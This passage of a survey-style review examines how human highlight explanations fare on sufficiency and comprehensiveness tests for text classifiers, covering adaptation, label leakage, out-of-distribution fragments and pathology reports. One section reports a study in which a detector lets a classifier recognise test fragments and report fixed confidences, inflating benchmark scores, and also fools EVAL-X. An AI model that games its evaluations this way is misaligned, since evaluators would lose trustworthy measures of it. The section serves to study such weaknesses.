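Probabilities can fall without any change in the answers. To find out what the highlights do to the answers, Carton and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three arrangements:

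- a model trained on full texts reads full texts;
- the same kind of model, again trained on full texts, reads only the highlights;
- a model trained on highlights reads only highlights. This is the adapted model.

The usual sufficiency test gives highlights to a model trained on full text. If accuracy drops, either the highlights lack information or the model is unfamiliar with fragments, and one can't tell which. The adapted model is used to fragments, so comparing it with the full-text model on the same highlights shows how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. Carton and colleagues call a highlight's usefulness to an ordinary model its "incidental" fidelity, and its potential usefulness to a model that has learned to use highlights its "potential" fidelity.

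In four of the six datasets, at least one model that read only highlights was more accurate than the model trained and tested on full texts. The researchers had expected the full-text model to be the most accurate every time, because it has all the information and gets no unfamiliar input.

A model can predict better from the highlight than from the full text because the highlight also conveys a person's decision about what to leave out. The annotator knew the task, usually had a label in mind, and left out the passages that could have misled the model. For Movie Reviews, the model receives about 80 chosen words instead of having to find them among nearly 800.

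Adapting the model helped in four of the six datasets, and by a significant margin on e-SNLI. In three of those four, the adapted model also beat the model that read full texts. Carton and colleagues found this encouraging for people who want to teach models with highlights. A model that learned to pick out the words people pick, and classified from those words alone, might be more accurate than one that reads the full text. These results are an upper limit, though, because people supplied the test highlights in the experiment. A model would have to produce its own and would make mistakes.

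### How a highlight can lower confidence and raise accuracy

The sufficiency scores and the accuracy results don't always agree. For RoBERTa, MultiRC highlights had a sufficiency of 0.85, meaning the model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.15 on average when it saw only the highlight, yet its accuracy rose. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.77 and accuracy dropped significantly. Accuracy also dropped on SST, even though sufficiency there was almost the same as on MultiRC.

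The MultiRC result makes sense because sufficiency is measured against the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. When the model is wrong on the full text, lower confidence in its answer is an improvement.

Suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions with a confidence of 0.90 each and gets 70 right. Given only the highlights, it changes its answer on 14 questions, and its confidence in the original answer falls to 0.20 on each of them. These changes correct ten mistakes and introduce four new ones. On the other 86 questions, the model keeps its answer, and its confidence falls by 0.06. The average loss of confidence is about 0.15, so sufficiency is 0.85, and accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent. If the changes had instead corrected four mistakes and introduced ten, sufficiency would still be 0.85, but accuracy would have fallen to 64 percent.

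The sufficiency score doesn't distinguish these two cases. A more accurate model also has fewer mistakes to correct, so a larger share of its prediction changes will be from right to wrong. And because e-SNLI has three labels, a model that changes a wrong prediction may switch to the other wrong label.

Carton and colleagues concluded that highlights that appear insufficient can still improve a model's performance, and that explanations should not be judged by probability-based scores alone. For example, after normalisation, MultiRC's highlights had lower sufficiency than SST's but were more useful for getting answers right.

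Their verdicts on the six datasets rest on accuracy:

| Dataset | Can a model that reads only highlights beat one that reads full texts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Yes | Strong |
| MultiRC | Yes, even without adaptation | Strong |
| FEVER | Yes | Strong |
| e-SNLI | Only after adaptation; without it, accuracy drops significantly | Mixed |
| SST | No | Poor |
| WikiAttack | No | Poor |

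The gain from adaptation on e-SNLI may overstate what the marked words themselves contribute. The dataset's annotators marked different amounts of text, in different places, for each label, so a model that trains on the highlights could learn to recognise the label from the pattern of marking, without understanding the words any better.

The poor verdicts on SST and WikiAttack also need qualification. In SST, an algorithm chose the words instead of a person. For WikiAttack, the researchers had highlights for only 1,049 comments and had to re-split them for the accuracy comparison, so the model trained on far fewer than the 115,859 labeled comments. The three datasets with strong verdicts are the ones in which people marked evidence in the most ordinary way, by picking out passages that support an answer. With only six datasets, this pattern could be chance, and Carton and colleagues warn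 that six are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions.

### Highlights in cancer pathology reports

All six datasets consist of general English. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied specialist documents with highlights from specialists, using 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. The task was to name the organ or tissue where the cancer began, from 69 options.

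The highlights were a by-product of the registries' work. Software labeled the reports automatically, and data specialists checked about a tenth of its results. A specialist who disagreed with the software's diagnosis had to enter the correct one and highlight the words in the report that supported it. This produced 99,125 usable highlights, far more than most such datasets contain. But they come from reports the software got wrong, which Metzner and colleagues acknowledge as a source of sampling bias. If those reports were unusually hard or oddly worded, the results may not apply to ordinary ones.

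The highlights are also very short. A report in the training set has 594 words on average, and a highlight has about 14, or roughly 4 percent of the text. More than a third of the training highlights have five words or fewer, and half of the prostate cancer highlights have only one or two.

Metzner and colleagues tested two versions of Clinical Longformer, a language model for long documents that was pretrained on medical text. One was the standard model, and the other had an added attention mechanism that weighs single words and phrases. They trained each version separately on the highlights only, the complements only, and the full reports, then tested every resulting model on the same 22,012 unseen full reports. In the 2020 study, by contrast, the adapted model was both trained and tested on highlights.

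| Training material | Accuracy, standard model | Macro-F1, standard model | Accuracy, extended model | Macro-F1, extended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 80.1% | 0.437 | 78.0% | 0.426 |
| Complements only | 88.1% | 0.553 | 90.0% | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the model's scores on each type of cancer, so rare cancers count as much as common ones. Each score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

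Models trained on highlights did worst, by eight to twelve percentage points of accuracy. It's surprising that the gap isn't larger. A model trained only on snippets of about 14 words still picked the correct site out of 69 about four times in five. Always guessing breast cancer, the most common label, would have been right for only 26 percent of the test reports.

Removing the highlights barely reduced performance. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the standard model, which is at the edge of the statistical uncertainty, and did not fall for the extended model. Macro-F1 fell by 0.014 and 0.018 respectively, a little more than chance would explain. Metzner and colleagues conclude that the highlights matter most for rare cancers. With many examples, a model can learn to recognise breast cancer from the rest of the report, but for a rare site the few marked words may be hard to replace.

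They also computed the two standard scores, and found that sufficiency was similar to that in earlier work on general English and comprehensiveness was lower. They took the probabilities from the training experiments, so the scores may compare differently trained models rather than one model on different inputs, and the results aren't strictly comparable with those of Carton and colleagues.

Metzner and colleagues sorted the 96,679 training highlights by sufficiency, on a scale where 1 is best, and kept those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 kept 97 percent of the highlights, and a threshold of 0.817 kept 84 percent. So for most highlights, the model's confidence in its prediction fell by less than 0.19 when it was given only the marked words. The share above the higher threshold was 95 percent for breast cancer but 70 percent for pancreatic cancer. Across the 69 cancer sites, more common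 sites had higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness. The researchers think this is because the model is more confident about common cancers, not because the annotation is better, since specialists have no obvious reason to mark common cancers more carefully.

The scores did not identify the most useful highlights for training. When the researchers added all the highlights to the full reports as training examples, the standard model's accuracy rose from 88.5 to 88.8 percent. It was 89.0 percent with only the highlights scoring above 0.2, and 88.8 percent with only those above 0.817. Adding the same number of new full reports instead raised accuracy to 90.3 percent. For the extended model, the corresponding figures ran from 90.0 to 90.4 percent with highlights and 90.8 percent with new reports. The researchers recommend that anyone who mainly wants accuracy pay annotators to label more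 documents.

### Newer models

Kamp and colleagues reached a similar view of the sufficiency score in December 2025, finding that highlights with good sufficiency were unlikely to help a model classify the text correctly. They attribute this to the words outside the highlight interfering with the marked ones. Giving models information about the highlights during training sometimes improved results on texts from a different domain, but the gains varied with the task and the type of model. A highlight's sufficiency also appeared to be unrelated to how well a model could learn to find the highlighted words, so a model can learn to find them even if its predictions don't depend on them.

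None of the studies described here runs both tests on human highlights with a large language model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest work includes a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues, cited by Kamp and colleagues, that compared word-importance scores calculated from large language models with explanations the models wrote when asked. The calculated scores were more faithful and closer to human highlights, but the study did not test how a model's answer changes when it is given only the text people marked. Pawar and colleagues altered factors that the models themselves had named, rather than text that people had marked. Metzner and colleagues decided against large language models because they wanted access to the model's internal parameters and because repeated training would have cost too much.

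The 2020 results aren't a reliable guide to what such a test would find. Comprehensiveness rose with model quality from logistic regression to RoBERTa, and if that trend continued, human highlights would be more necessary for the models of 2026. But current models were trained on so much text that they may be better at inferring a label from what remains after a deletion, which would make the highlights less necessary. They may also handle fragments better than RoBERTa did, which would make the highlights more sufficient.

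### What "neither sufficient nor necessary" means in numbers

Carton and colleagues found that human highlights "do not necessarily have high sufficiency or comprehensiveness". The stronger claim that highlights are often neither sufficient nor necessary combines two results they reported separately. They give average scores for each test but don't count the highlights that failed both. A dataset can have middling scores on both tests because half of its highlights fail only the first and the other half fail only the second.

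For RoBERTa, "not sufficient" means that its confidence fell by an average of 0.15 on MultiRC and 0.23 on e-SNLI when it saw only the highlight. Scores varied widely between e-SNLI pairs, so the loss must be much smaller than 0.23 for some and much larger for others. "Not necessary" means that deleting the highlight lowered the model's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. Although the scale runs to 1, a model that is nearly certain in a balanced two-label task can lose only about 0.5. At the upper end of the range, deleting the highlight therefore removes most of the confidence the model could lose, and it would be odd to call such a highlight unnecessary.

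The statement therefore holds only for some datasets. On MultiRC, FEVER and Movie Reviews, highlights are sufficient in the sense that matters to most users, because a model can classify at least as well from them as from the full text. Highlights come closest to being necessary on e-SNLI. The pathology highlights are mostly sufficient by the usual score but not necessary, because a model does about as well without them. Only the SST and WikiAttack highlights fall short on both tests, with poor accuracy from the highlights and lower comprehensiveness than on the question and claim tasks.

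## Faults in the tests themselves

Part of WikiAttack's poor result comes from comments in which the annotators had nothing to mark. The empty highlight of "makes sense . have a good one ." has a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.971, but Carton, Rathore and Tan report a comprehensiveness of 0.0 for it. The sufficiency is high because of the model's default answer. The comprehensiveness would be 0 for any model, because the complement of an empty highlight is the full comment.

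Normalising the scores removes the contradiction, but an annotator who rightly marked nothing then gets the lowest possible score on both tests. The evidence that a comment is harmless is the absence of an insult, which we can't test by keeping or deleting words. Sun counts how often the prediction changes instead of measuring how far the probability moves. This doesn't help either, because the empty highlight passes whenever the model answers "no attack" on an empty input. The scores for harmless comments are therefore an artefact, and an average over the whole dataset mixes them with the scores for real attacks.

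Carton, Rathore and Tan blame the test in a second case. In the e-SNLI pair about the man on the couch, the highlighted verbs "sits" and "laying" have a sufficiency of 0.002 and a comprehensiveness of 0.999. Carton and colleagues suggest that the highlight is actually sufficient and that the model never learned that sitting excludes lying down, a kind of failure they consider inevitable in machine learning.

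The comprehensiveness score makes this explanation doubtful. The model lost almost all confidence in its prediction when the researchers deleted the two verbs, so it did rely on them, at least inside complete sentences. It could not reach the same answer from "sits" and "laying" alone, perhaps because nothing indicates that both verbs describe the same man, or perhaps because it handles two-word inputs badly. In either case, the low sufficiency score is accurate for this model and is misleading only if we read it as a criticism of the annotator.

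### Inputs unlike the training data

When a model's confidence falls on a text with most of its words deleted, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be for images. Their classifier correctly labeled 76.68 percent of the images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. New models trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall came from unfamiliarity.

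They turned this into a method called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which tests whether an explanation method has found the important pixels:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their supposed importance.
2. Replace the top share of them with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged images, five times over, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
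4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after replacing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry any information about the label. They deliberately ranked the twelve useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed those features, so the worst possible ranking looked decent. With retraining, accuracy did not change until all twelve were gone.

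Retraining, however, produces a different model from the one the explanation was about, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. If every comment in a set contained two insults, a new model trained without the first insult would learn from the second. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

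Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that Hooker and colleagues' reasoning is too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, the change to the input clearly caused the drop, and that a model trained on such inputs would have been a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on an unfamiliar input, the answer depends largely on things the data never influenced, such as the model's initial tendencies and the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

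Their example is a BERT model (a language model similar to RoBERTa) trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, we replace it with a mask symbol that did not appear in this training, so the model's output for the symbol is more or less arbitrary. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but the first gives the mask symbol alone 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. Masking "superb" then lowers the probability by 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, a difference that nothing in the training data explains.

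Hase and colleagues propose training models on fragments so that fragments are no longer unfamiliar inputs. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. The resulting models were much more robust to missing words and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets. The researchers also compared five ways of removing a word, including deleting it, replacing it with a special symbol and hiding it from the model's attention. Some produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the change in training helped far more.

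This repair uses one model for both the task and the test, and unlike ROAR, it works for single texts. But it only applies if the builders train the model this way from the start. Retraining a classifier already in use would, by Hase and colleagues' argument, produce a different model. The 2020 scores for human highlights come from models that weren't trained this way, so arbitrary responses to fragments may have affected them. That would fit the finding that RoBERTa's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept changing after its accuracy had settled.

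### Highlights that give away the label

A more direct way to prepare a model for highlights is to train it on them, but this risks label leakage. Unlike random deletions, a person's choice of which words to mark can reveal the label, regardless of what those words mean.

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) compares both kinds of model. The unadapted BERT model was trained only on full texts, and the adapted one on both full texts and highlight-only texts. In the 2020 study, the adapted model was trained on highlights alone. The table gives the accuracy of the two 2021 models.

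| Dataset | Full text | Highlights only, unadapted model | Highlights only, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | far above the full-text figure |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | slightly above it |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | close to 100% |

On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, BERT was more accurate with the highlights than with the whole passage, even though it had never trained on fragments. With only the highlights, it got about 26 percent of the questions wrong, but it got 27 percent of those right with the full passage. So out of 1,000 questions, using the highlights instead of the full passage made about 70 correct answers wrong and about 128 wrong answers right.

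These figures are for deleted words. Replacing each missing word with a mask symbol instead made the unadapted model do worse on all three datasets. After adaptation, the two methods gave almost identical results. This is good evidence for the unfamiliarity problem, because the information in the highlight stayed the same and only the model's experience with the format changed.

The near-perfect result on e-SNLI is suspicious for a different reason. No model reading the full sentences came close to it. Carton, Kanoria and Tan think label leakage probably caused it, since the annotators followed different marking rules for each label. For example, a highlight with no words from the first sentence always belongs to a neutral pair, so a model can learn to predict "neutral" whenever those words are missing, without understanding anything in the second sentence.

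They conclude that the unadapted model gives too low a value for the highlights because it handles fragments poorly, and that the adapted model gives too high a value because it can learn to use the leak. The true value should lie between the two figures.

In the 2020 results, adaptation raised accuracy on four of six datasets, so the adapted and unadapted figures cannot always be the upper and lower limits. The adapted models in that study had no full texts to learn from, and for WikiAttack there were only about a thousand highlighted comments, so an adapted model may score too low because it has had too little training.

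An unadapted model can also score too high. If it predicts "no attack" for any short input, it is right about nearly every harmless comment, whatever the annotator marked. Annotators who know the answer leave misleading passages out of their highlights, which also helps a model that has never trained on highlights. The two figures are a useful rough range but not strict limits.

Taken as a range, the two figures show a clear benefit from highlights on only one of the three datasets, MultiRC, where both are above the full-text accuracy. Leakage is also least likely there, because annotators marked similar amounts of text for true and false answers. FEVER's range is narrow and contains the full-text figure, so the highlights are about as useful as the full text. The range for e-SNLI runs from 74 to almost 100 percent, which doesn't show whether highlights help or hurt. The predicted order of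 usefulness, with MultiRC first and e-SNLI last or unclear, matched the gains that the researchers later got from training with highlights.

### What the sufficiency score measures

Adaptation changes the model but not the score. Kamp and colleagues asked whether the score measures what people use it to measure. They reasoned that if highlights with good sufficiency scores are informative, models should easily learn which words belong to them, and information about those words should improve classification. They tested this on six datasets.

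| Dataset | Task | Share of the text highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| AURC-8 | Does a sentence contain an argument on a given topic? | 41% |
| SST | Is a film review snippet positive or negative? | 46% |
| HateXplain | Is a post hate speech, offensive or normal? | 19% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | 21% |
| CoNLL-chunk | Does a sentence contain a certain kind of phrase? | 1% |
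| CoNLL-NER | Does a sentence contain a certain kind of name? | 7% |

Only HateXplain and e-SNLI come with words that people marked to explain a label. For AURC-8 and the two CoNLL sets, Kamp and colleagues repurposed word-level labels from other tasks. For example, if the task is to say whether a sentence mentions a person, the person's name is treated as the highlight. They also split some datasets by topic, phrase type or method of combining annotations, which gave 14 versions of the tasks.

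They trained four models on each version, training each model three times with different random seeds. BERT and ModernBERT read a text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo read it from left to right, like the large language models behind chatbots. All four are very small by current standards, with 110 to 160 million parameters.

For the first test they trained each model to pick out the highlighted words, and compared it with a baseline that gives every word whichever of the two labels is more common. For the second test they used attention regularisation, which penalises the model during training when its attention (the weight it gives each word) differs from the human highlight. They then checked whether this model classified ordinary full texts better than one trained without the penalty.

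The extra training helped in about half of the cases, but few of the gains were consistent across the three runs. On average, BERT improved on 6 of the 14 versions, Pythia on 7, ModernBERT on 8 and GPT-Neo on 6. The gains were consistent for 5 of BERT's 6 versions, 3 of Pythia's 7, 2 of ModernBERT's 8 and none of GPT-Neo's. The most practical gain was BERT's on arguments about topics it had not trained on. Its F1 score there rose by 14 percent from 0.692, nearly reaching its performance on familiar topics, where the gain was 1 percent.

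Sufficiency scores predicted almost none of this. Kamp and colleagues expected datasets with a low score, which is good in ERASER's convention, to benefit most. For BERT, the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.49), but with six datasets it could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, it was weak or absent. A dataset's score did not correlate with how well models learned to find the highlighted words.

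For individual texts, the relationship was reversed, if it existed at all. Models tended to classify a text correctly when its score was high, meaning that the highlight alone was much less convincing than the full text. On the task where attention regularisation had helped BERT most, the regularised model's accuracy was 62 points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

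Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues compute the score for the correct label. In a task with two labels, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means it classified the text correctly. The score can fall below −0.5 only if the model misclassified the full text. Kamp and colleagues observed both thresholds in BERT's results on unfamiliar argument topics, where every prediction with a score above 0.5 was right and every one below −0.5 was wrong. The positive correlation is therefore weak evidence about the highlights themselves.

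It does support their proposal to call the score "contextual impact", since the score measures only what the unmarked words contribute. If a model has learned nothing and gives every input 0.5, all its scores are 0, and every highlight looks perfectly sufficient. If a model classifies well by using shortcuts in the unmarked words, its scores can be high even for an informative highlight. In both cases the score correctly measures the effect of the context but is a misleading rating of the annotator's work.

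The score also differed between models given the same highlights. BERT's average scores were mostly positive and ModernBERT's mostly negative, so unmarked words generally helped BERT and hurt ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues suspect that the two models react differently to missing connecting words, which would be another case of the unfamiliarity problem. How the words were removed mattered less here than in the work of Carton, Kanoria and Tan. Deletion and masking produced scores of the same sign on 13 of the 14 versions for BERT and on 12 for Pythia.

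One result does concern the highlights. Several people marked each post in HateXplain, and Kamp and colleagues compared the words that anyone had marked with the words that everyone had marked. With the larger set, the score was lower for all four models, and the models mostly learned better. Words that only one annotator marked were apparently worth keeping.

### Raising the scores without a better explanation

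Researchers still use these tests to rank explanation methods, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency "widely adopted". Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) how easily someone could come top of such a ranking. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

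Their trick depends on the fact that a highlight or a complement looks nothing like a normal text. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an original text, a highlight for a certain label or a text with that highlight removed, and put it in front of an ordinary classifier:

- An original text goes to the classifier as usual.
- For a highlight, the system reports a confidence of 1 in the label that the highlight supports.
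- For a text with the highlight removed, the system reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

The predictions and explanations stay the same on normal texts. The table shows the effect on ERASER's film reviews, with the top 10 percent of words as the highlight. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of ERASER's sufficiency score, so higher is better in every column.

| How the highlight was chosen | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
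|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Random words with the detector beat every genuine method without it on both measures. The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 in all eight cases.

Sufficiency was already close to its limit. If the classifier's confidence in the full text is $c$, sufficiency cannot exceed $1 - c$ and comprehensiveness cannot exceed $c$, so their sum cannot exceed 1. With LIME on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the detector raised the sum from 0.16 to 1.00. On MultiRC and FEVER, the detector sometimes mistook a full text for a fragment and the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points, so the claim that nothing else changes is not quite true there.

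Nobody built the classifiers of 2020 to cheat on these tests, so the scores of human highlights are not inflated in this way. But the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on fragments need not be related to its behaviour on whole texts. A similar gap can arise by accident, in either direction, and would make the scores wrong.

Training on random fragments, as Hase and colleagues propose, would narrow the accidental gap but would not stop a designer who adds a detector on purpose. Another proposed fix is EVAL-X, which scores a highlight with a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked texts. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, such as a system that selects a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues fooled it as well, by selecting the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data,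 of the label the classifier had predicted. With ten words, the evaluator reached 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with the classifier's own 92.5 percent. EVAL-X rejects a highlight only if accuracy falls sharply, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean by more than 10 percent. The highlights therefore passed, even though the selected words had no connection to how the classifier had reached its prediction.

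This second trick is closer to what an annotator does. An annotator who decides that a review is positive and then looks for words typical of positive reviews would also score well on EVAL-X, whether or not the classifier uses those words.

### Language models that answer from memory

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models because deleting a word from the input does not remove what the model learned in training. They cite studies in which models still predicted a sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed one, and in which models answered questions without the necessary information. Their opinion paper reports no new experiments and concerns the explanations that models write for their own answers, but the objection applies equally to human highlights.

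One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. A model that remembers the album can confirm this from the highlight, from the rest of the passage, or from the claim alone, so the highlight looks both sufficient and unnecessary. It is indeed unnecessary for this model, and Herrewijnen and colleagues concede something similar when they write that an unchanged prediction can itself be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. But calling the highlight sufficient is misleading, because it contributed nothing to the answer.

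The empty-input baseline would reveal when the model is answering from memory. If the model is just as confident with the claim and no Wikipedia extract, there is no gap in confidence between full text and empty text, and the normalised scores are undefined. A tester could find and exclude such cases but could not score them. Memory works like the "no attack" default in WikiAttack, but its effect varies from text to text, so a single baseline for the whole dataset would miss it.

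Herrewijnen and colleagues identify other sources of error. A model may refuse to answer when words are missing from the text, or give different answers to the same input on different runs. Removing a comma can change its output, so some of the effect of deleting a highlight may be unrelated to the meaning of the marked words. Repeated runs would show how much of a change is noise, and a comparison with random deletions of the same length, like the one in ROAR, would show how much comes from disturbing the text at all.

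Tests of chain-of-thought reasoning have related problems. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Tutek and colleagues argue that a model may reconstruct an erased reasoning step from knowledge stored in its parameters. They therefore make the model unlearn the step and compare its answers before and after. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a necessity measure that blocked parts of the model's attention distinguished two models but ranked them in the opposite order to the researchers' prediction. Neither study used human highlights, but both suggest that hiding text from a language model is a poor way to test whether the model needs it.

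Some researchers prefer to rewrite texts instead of deleting words. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words of a text unchanged and uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps with fluent phrases. Half of the new texts are meant to keep the original label and half to switch it. A simple model fitted to the classifier's outputs on 20 such texts then estimates the importance of each word.

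They tested this on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 each on sentiment, hateful language and grammatical acceptability. The score measures how highly the method ranks the words that people had marked, and a random ranking would get 0.5. The method scored 0.681 on sentiment and 0.598 on grammatical acceptability, compared with 0.665 and 0.540 for integrated gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals. It beat ordinary LIME, which deletes words, by 34 to 135 percent.

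These results don't show that rewriting fixes the sufficiency test. Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and Mihaila and colleagues did not report whether the rankings were more faithful to the classifiers. They included only texts that the classifiers had labeled correctly, where people's reasons and the classifiers' are more likely to match. For two of the three tasks, they developed their instructions using highlights produced by Claude, so the method may partly reproduce Claude's choices of important words.

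Their rewriting would also need changes to serve as a sufficiency test. If we keep only "superb" and ask the language model to fill in the rest of the review so that it stays positive, the classifier will probably label the result positive, but it would do the same if we had kept only "cinema". A sufficiency test needs replacements that are neutral about the label. Balkır and colleagues tried to get them by training their language model only on harmless text, which is possible for abuse but hard for sentiment, because almost any fluent review leans positive or negative.

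## What annotators mark and what they leave out

A highlight that lacks part of the evidence would score poorly even on a flawless test. Annotators may leave such gaps because they mark the words that most strikingly support the label rather than everything that determines it. If so, an annotator who has marked one insult will tend to skip the next, which leaves a highlight that is sufficient but not necessary. An annotator who marks a telling date will skip the less striking words that show what the date refers to, which leaves an insufficient highlight. Annotators will also leave out words that favour another label and evidence that consists of something being absent. If the cause is a habit of attention, they should leave out the same things even when instructed to mark all the evidence.

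### Missing duplicates and missing context

The Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which was marked by annotators, fits the first prediction. Its author swears at whoever deleted a page about the dreamtime festival and ends with an insult. Carton and colleagues found that the marked attack was sufficient for the model's classification but not necessary.

The instructions don't explain this omission, since they asked the students to mark every attack. Some students may have marked the second attack, but the highlight includes only words that most of the comment's readers marked. If two of four students marked it, the vote removed it. This would fit Kamp and colleagues' finding that pooling all annotators' marks on hateful posts brought the highlights closer to sufficiency.

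In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) don't consider it an error to leave repeated evidence unmarked. If "great" occurs twice in a review, marking one occurrence is a valid justification for "positive". But the model may just as validly use the other occurrence, and then the test can't show whether the highlight matches the model's evidence. In their view, a justification can be good without being complete, but testers need it to be complete.

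The FEVER highlight for *No Way Out* omits context rather than duplicate evidence. It includes the release date but not the album's title. Someone looking for support would notice the date because it matches the claim. The title supports nothing by itself, but without it a reader can't be sure what "It" in "It was released" refers to.

An annotator who has just read the title knows what "It" refers to and may not feel that anything is missing. Some guidelines explicitly allow people to fill in these gaps. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), experts judged passages that models had selected from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They had to take the passages at face value, but they could look up a pronoun's referent, a sentence's subject, or a definition given elsewhere. By that standard, the FEVER highlight is probably good enough. A model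 in a deletion test cannot look anything up, so the highlight's very low sufficiency (0.005) is partly due to the test being stricter.

Carton and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate failures, and they don't count how often such omissions occur. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in a set of texts, which gives a better idea of how common omissions are. The figures below follow from their counts for film reviews and for articles on clinical trials, where the task is to decide whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change some outcome.

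| Texts | Passages marked per case | Words per passage | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary marking | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.5% |
| Film reviews, all evidence | 11.8 | 12.8 | 19.1% |
| Clinical trials, ordinary marking | 1.3 | 40.3 | 1.4% |
| Clinical trials, all evidence | 5.0 | 35.2 | 4.5% |

In the trial articles, the ordinary highlights left out whole passages. Medical professionals who looked for all the evidence marked almost four times as many passages, of about the same length. In the film reviews, the number of passages rose by only about half, while their length nearly doubled, so much of the additional text may come from wider boundaries rather than new evidence. The comparison isn't controlled, because the texts and annotators differ as well as the instructions. Complete marking may be rare because it takes so long, with a professional needing 31 minutes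 on average for one trial article.

### Evidence by absence

A harmless comment has no insult to mark, so annotators would have to mark the whole comment to prove this to someone who sees only the marked words.

However, a highlight is a selection from the words present and carries no information about the words outside it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of language models, uses a similar principle in its prompts, which let the model conclude that the answer is negative only if the evidence is "complete for the exact scope of the question". Otherwise, the model must answer that it doesn't know. An empty highlight meets this condition only for someone who also knows that the annotator looked for every attack and found none, which the model in a sufficiency test doesn't know. An adapted model could learn to treat empty highlights as harmless, but then it would be using the annotator's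 decision as evidence, which is label leakage.

When a sentence pair is neutral, annotators can highlight relevant words but not the reason the pair is neutral. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss an e-SNLI pair whose premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and whose hypothesis adds that the man is running on the sidewalk. The highlight includes the words about running. The pair is neutral because the premise neither mentions running nor rules it out, and no word in either sentence expresses that. If the premise had described a runner, the same highlight would suit an entailment label. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, only the explanations that annotators wrote after highlighting justify a neutral label.

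Researchers have often removed examples whose labels are hard to explain by highlighting text. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the FEVER claims labeled "not enough info" when they built ERASER. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, left neutral texts out of their sentiment data because they considered highlighting ill-defined for such texts. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend checking before annotation starts whether highlighting can explain a label.

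*Check-COVID* (2023), a dataset for checking news claims against scientific abstracts, creates its "not enough info" cases without asking annotators to mark evidence for them. Annotators select a minimal set of sentences that is enough to support or refute a claim. The researchers then pair the claim with a sentence from the same abstract that the annotator did not select. This assumes that unselected sentences contain no evidence. But a minimal set can omit duplicate evidence, so an unselected sentence could support the claim by itself, making the label wrong.

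The annotation format would leave marks missing on harmless comments and neutral pairs even if annotators noticed absent things as easily as present ones, so their absence does not support the claim about salience.

### Fidelity curves

Comprehensiveness shows whether duplicates remain outside the highlight, but neither score reveals how the words inside it relate to each other. Carton and colleagues introduced fidelity curves to find out:

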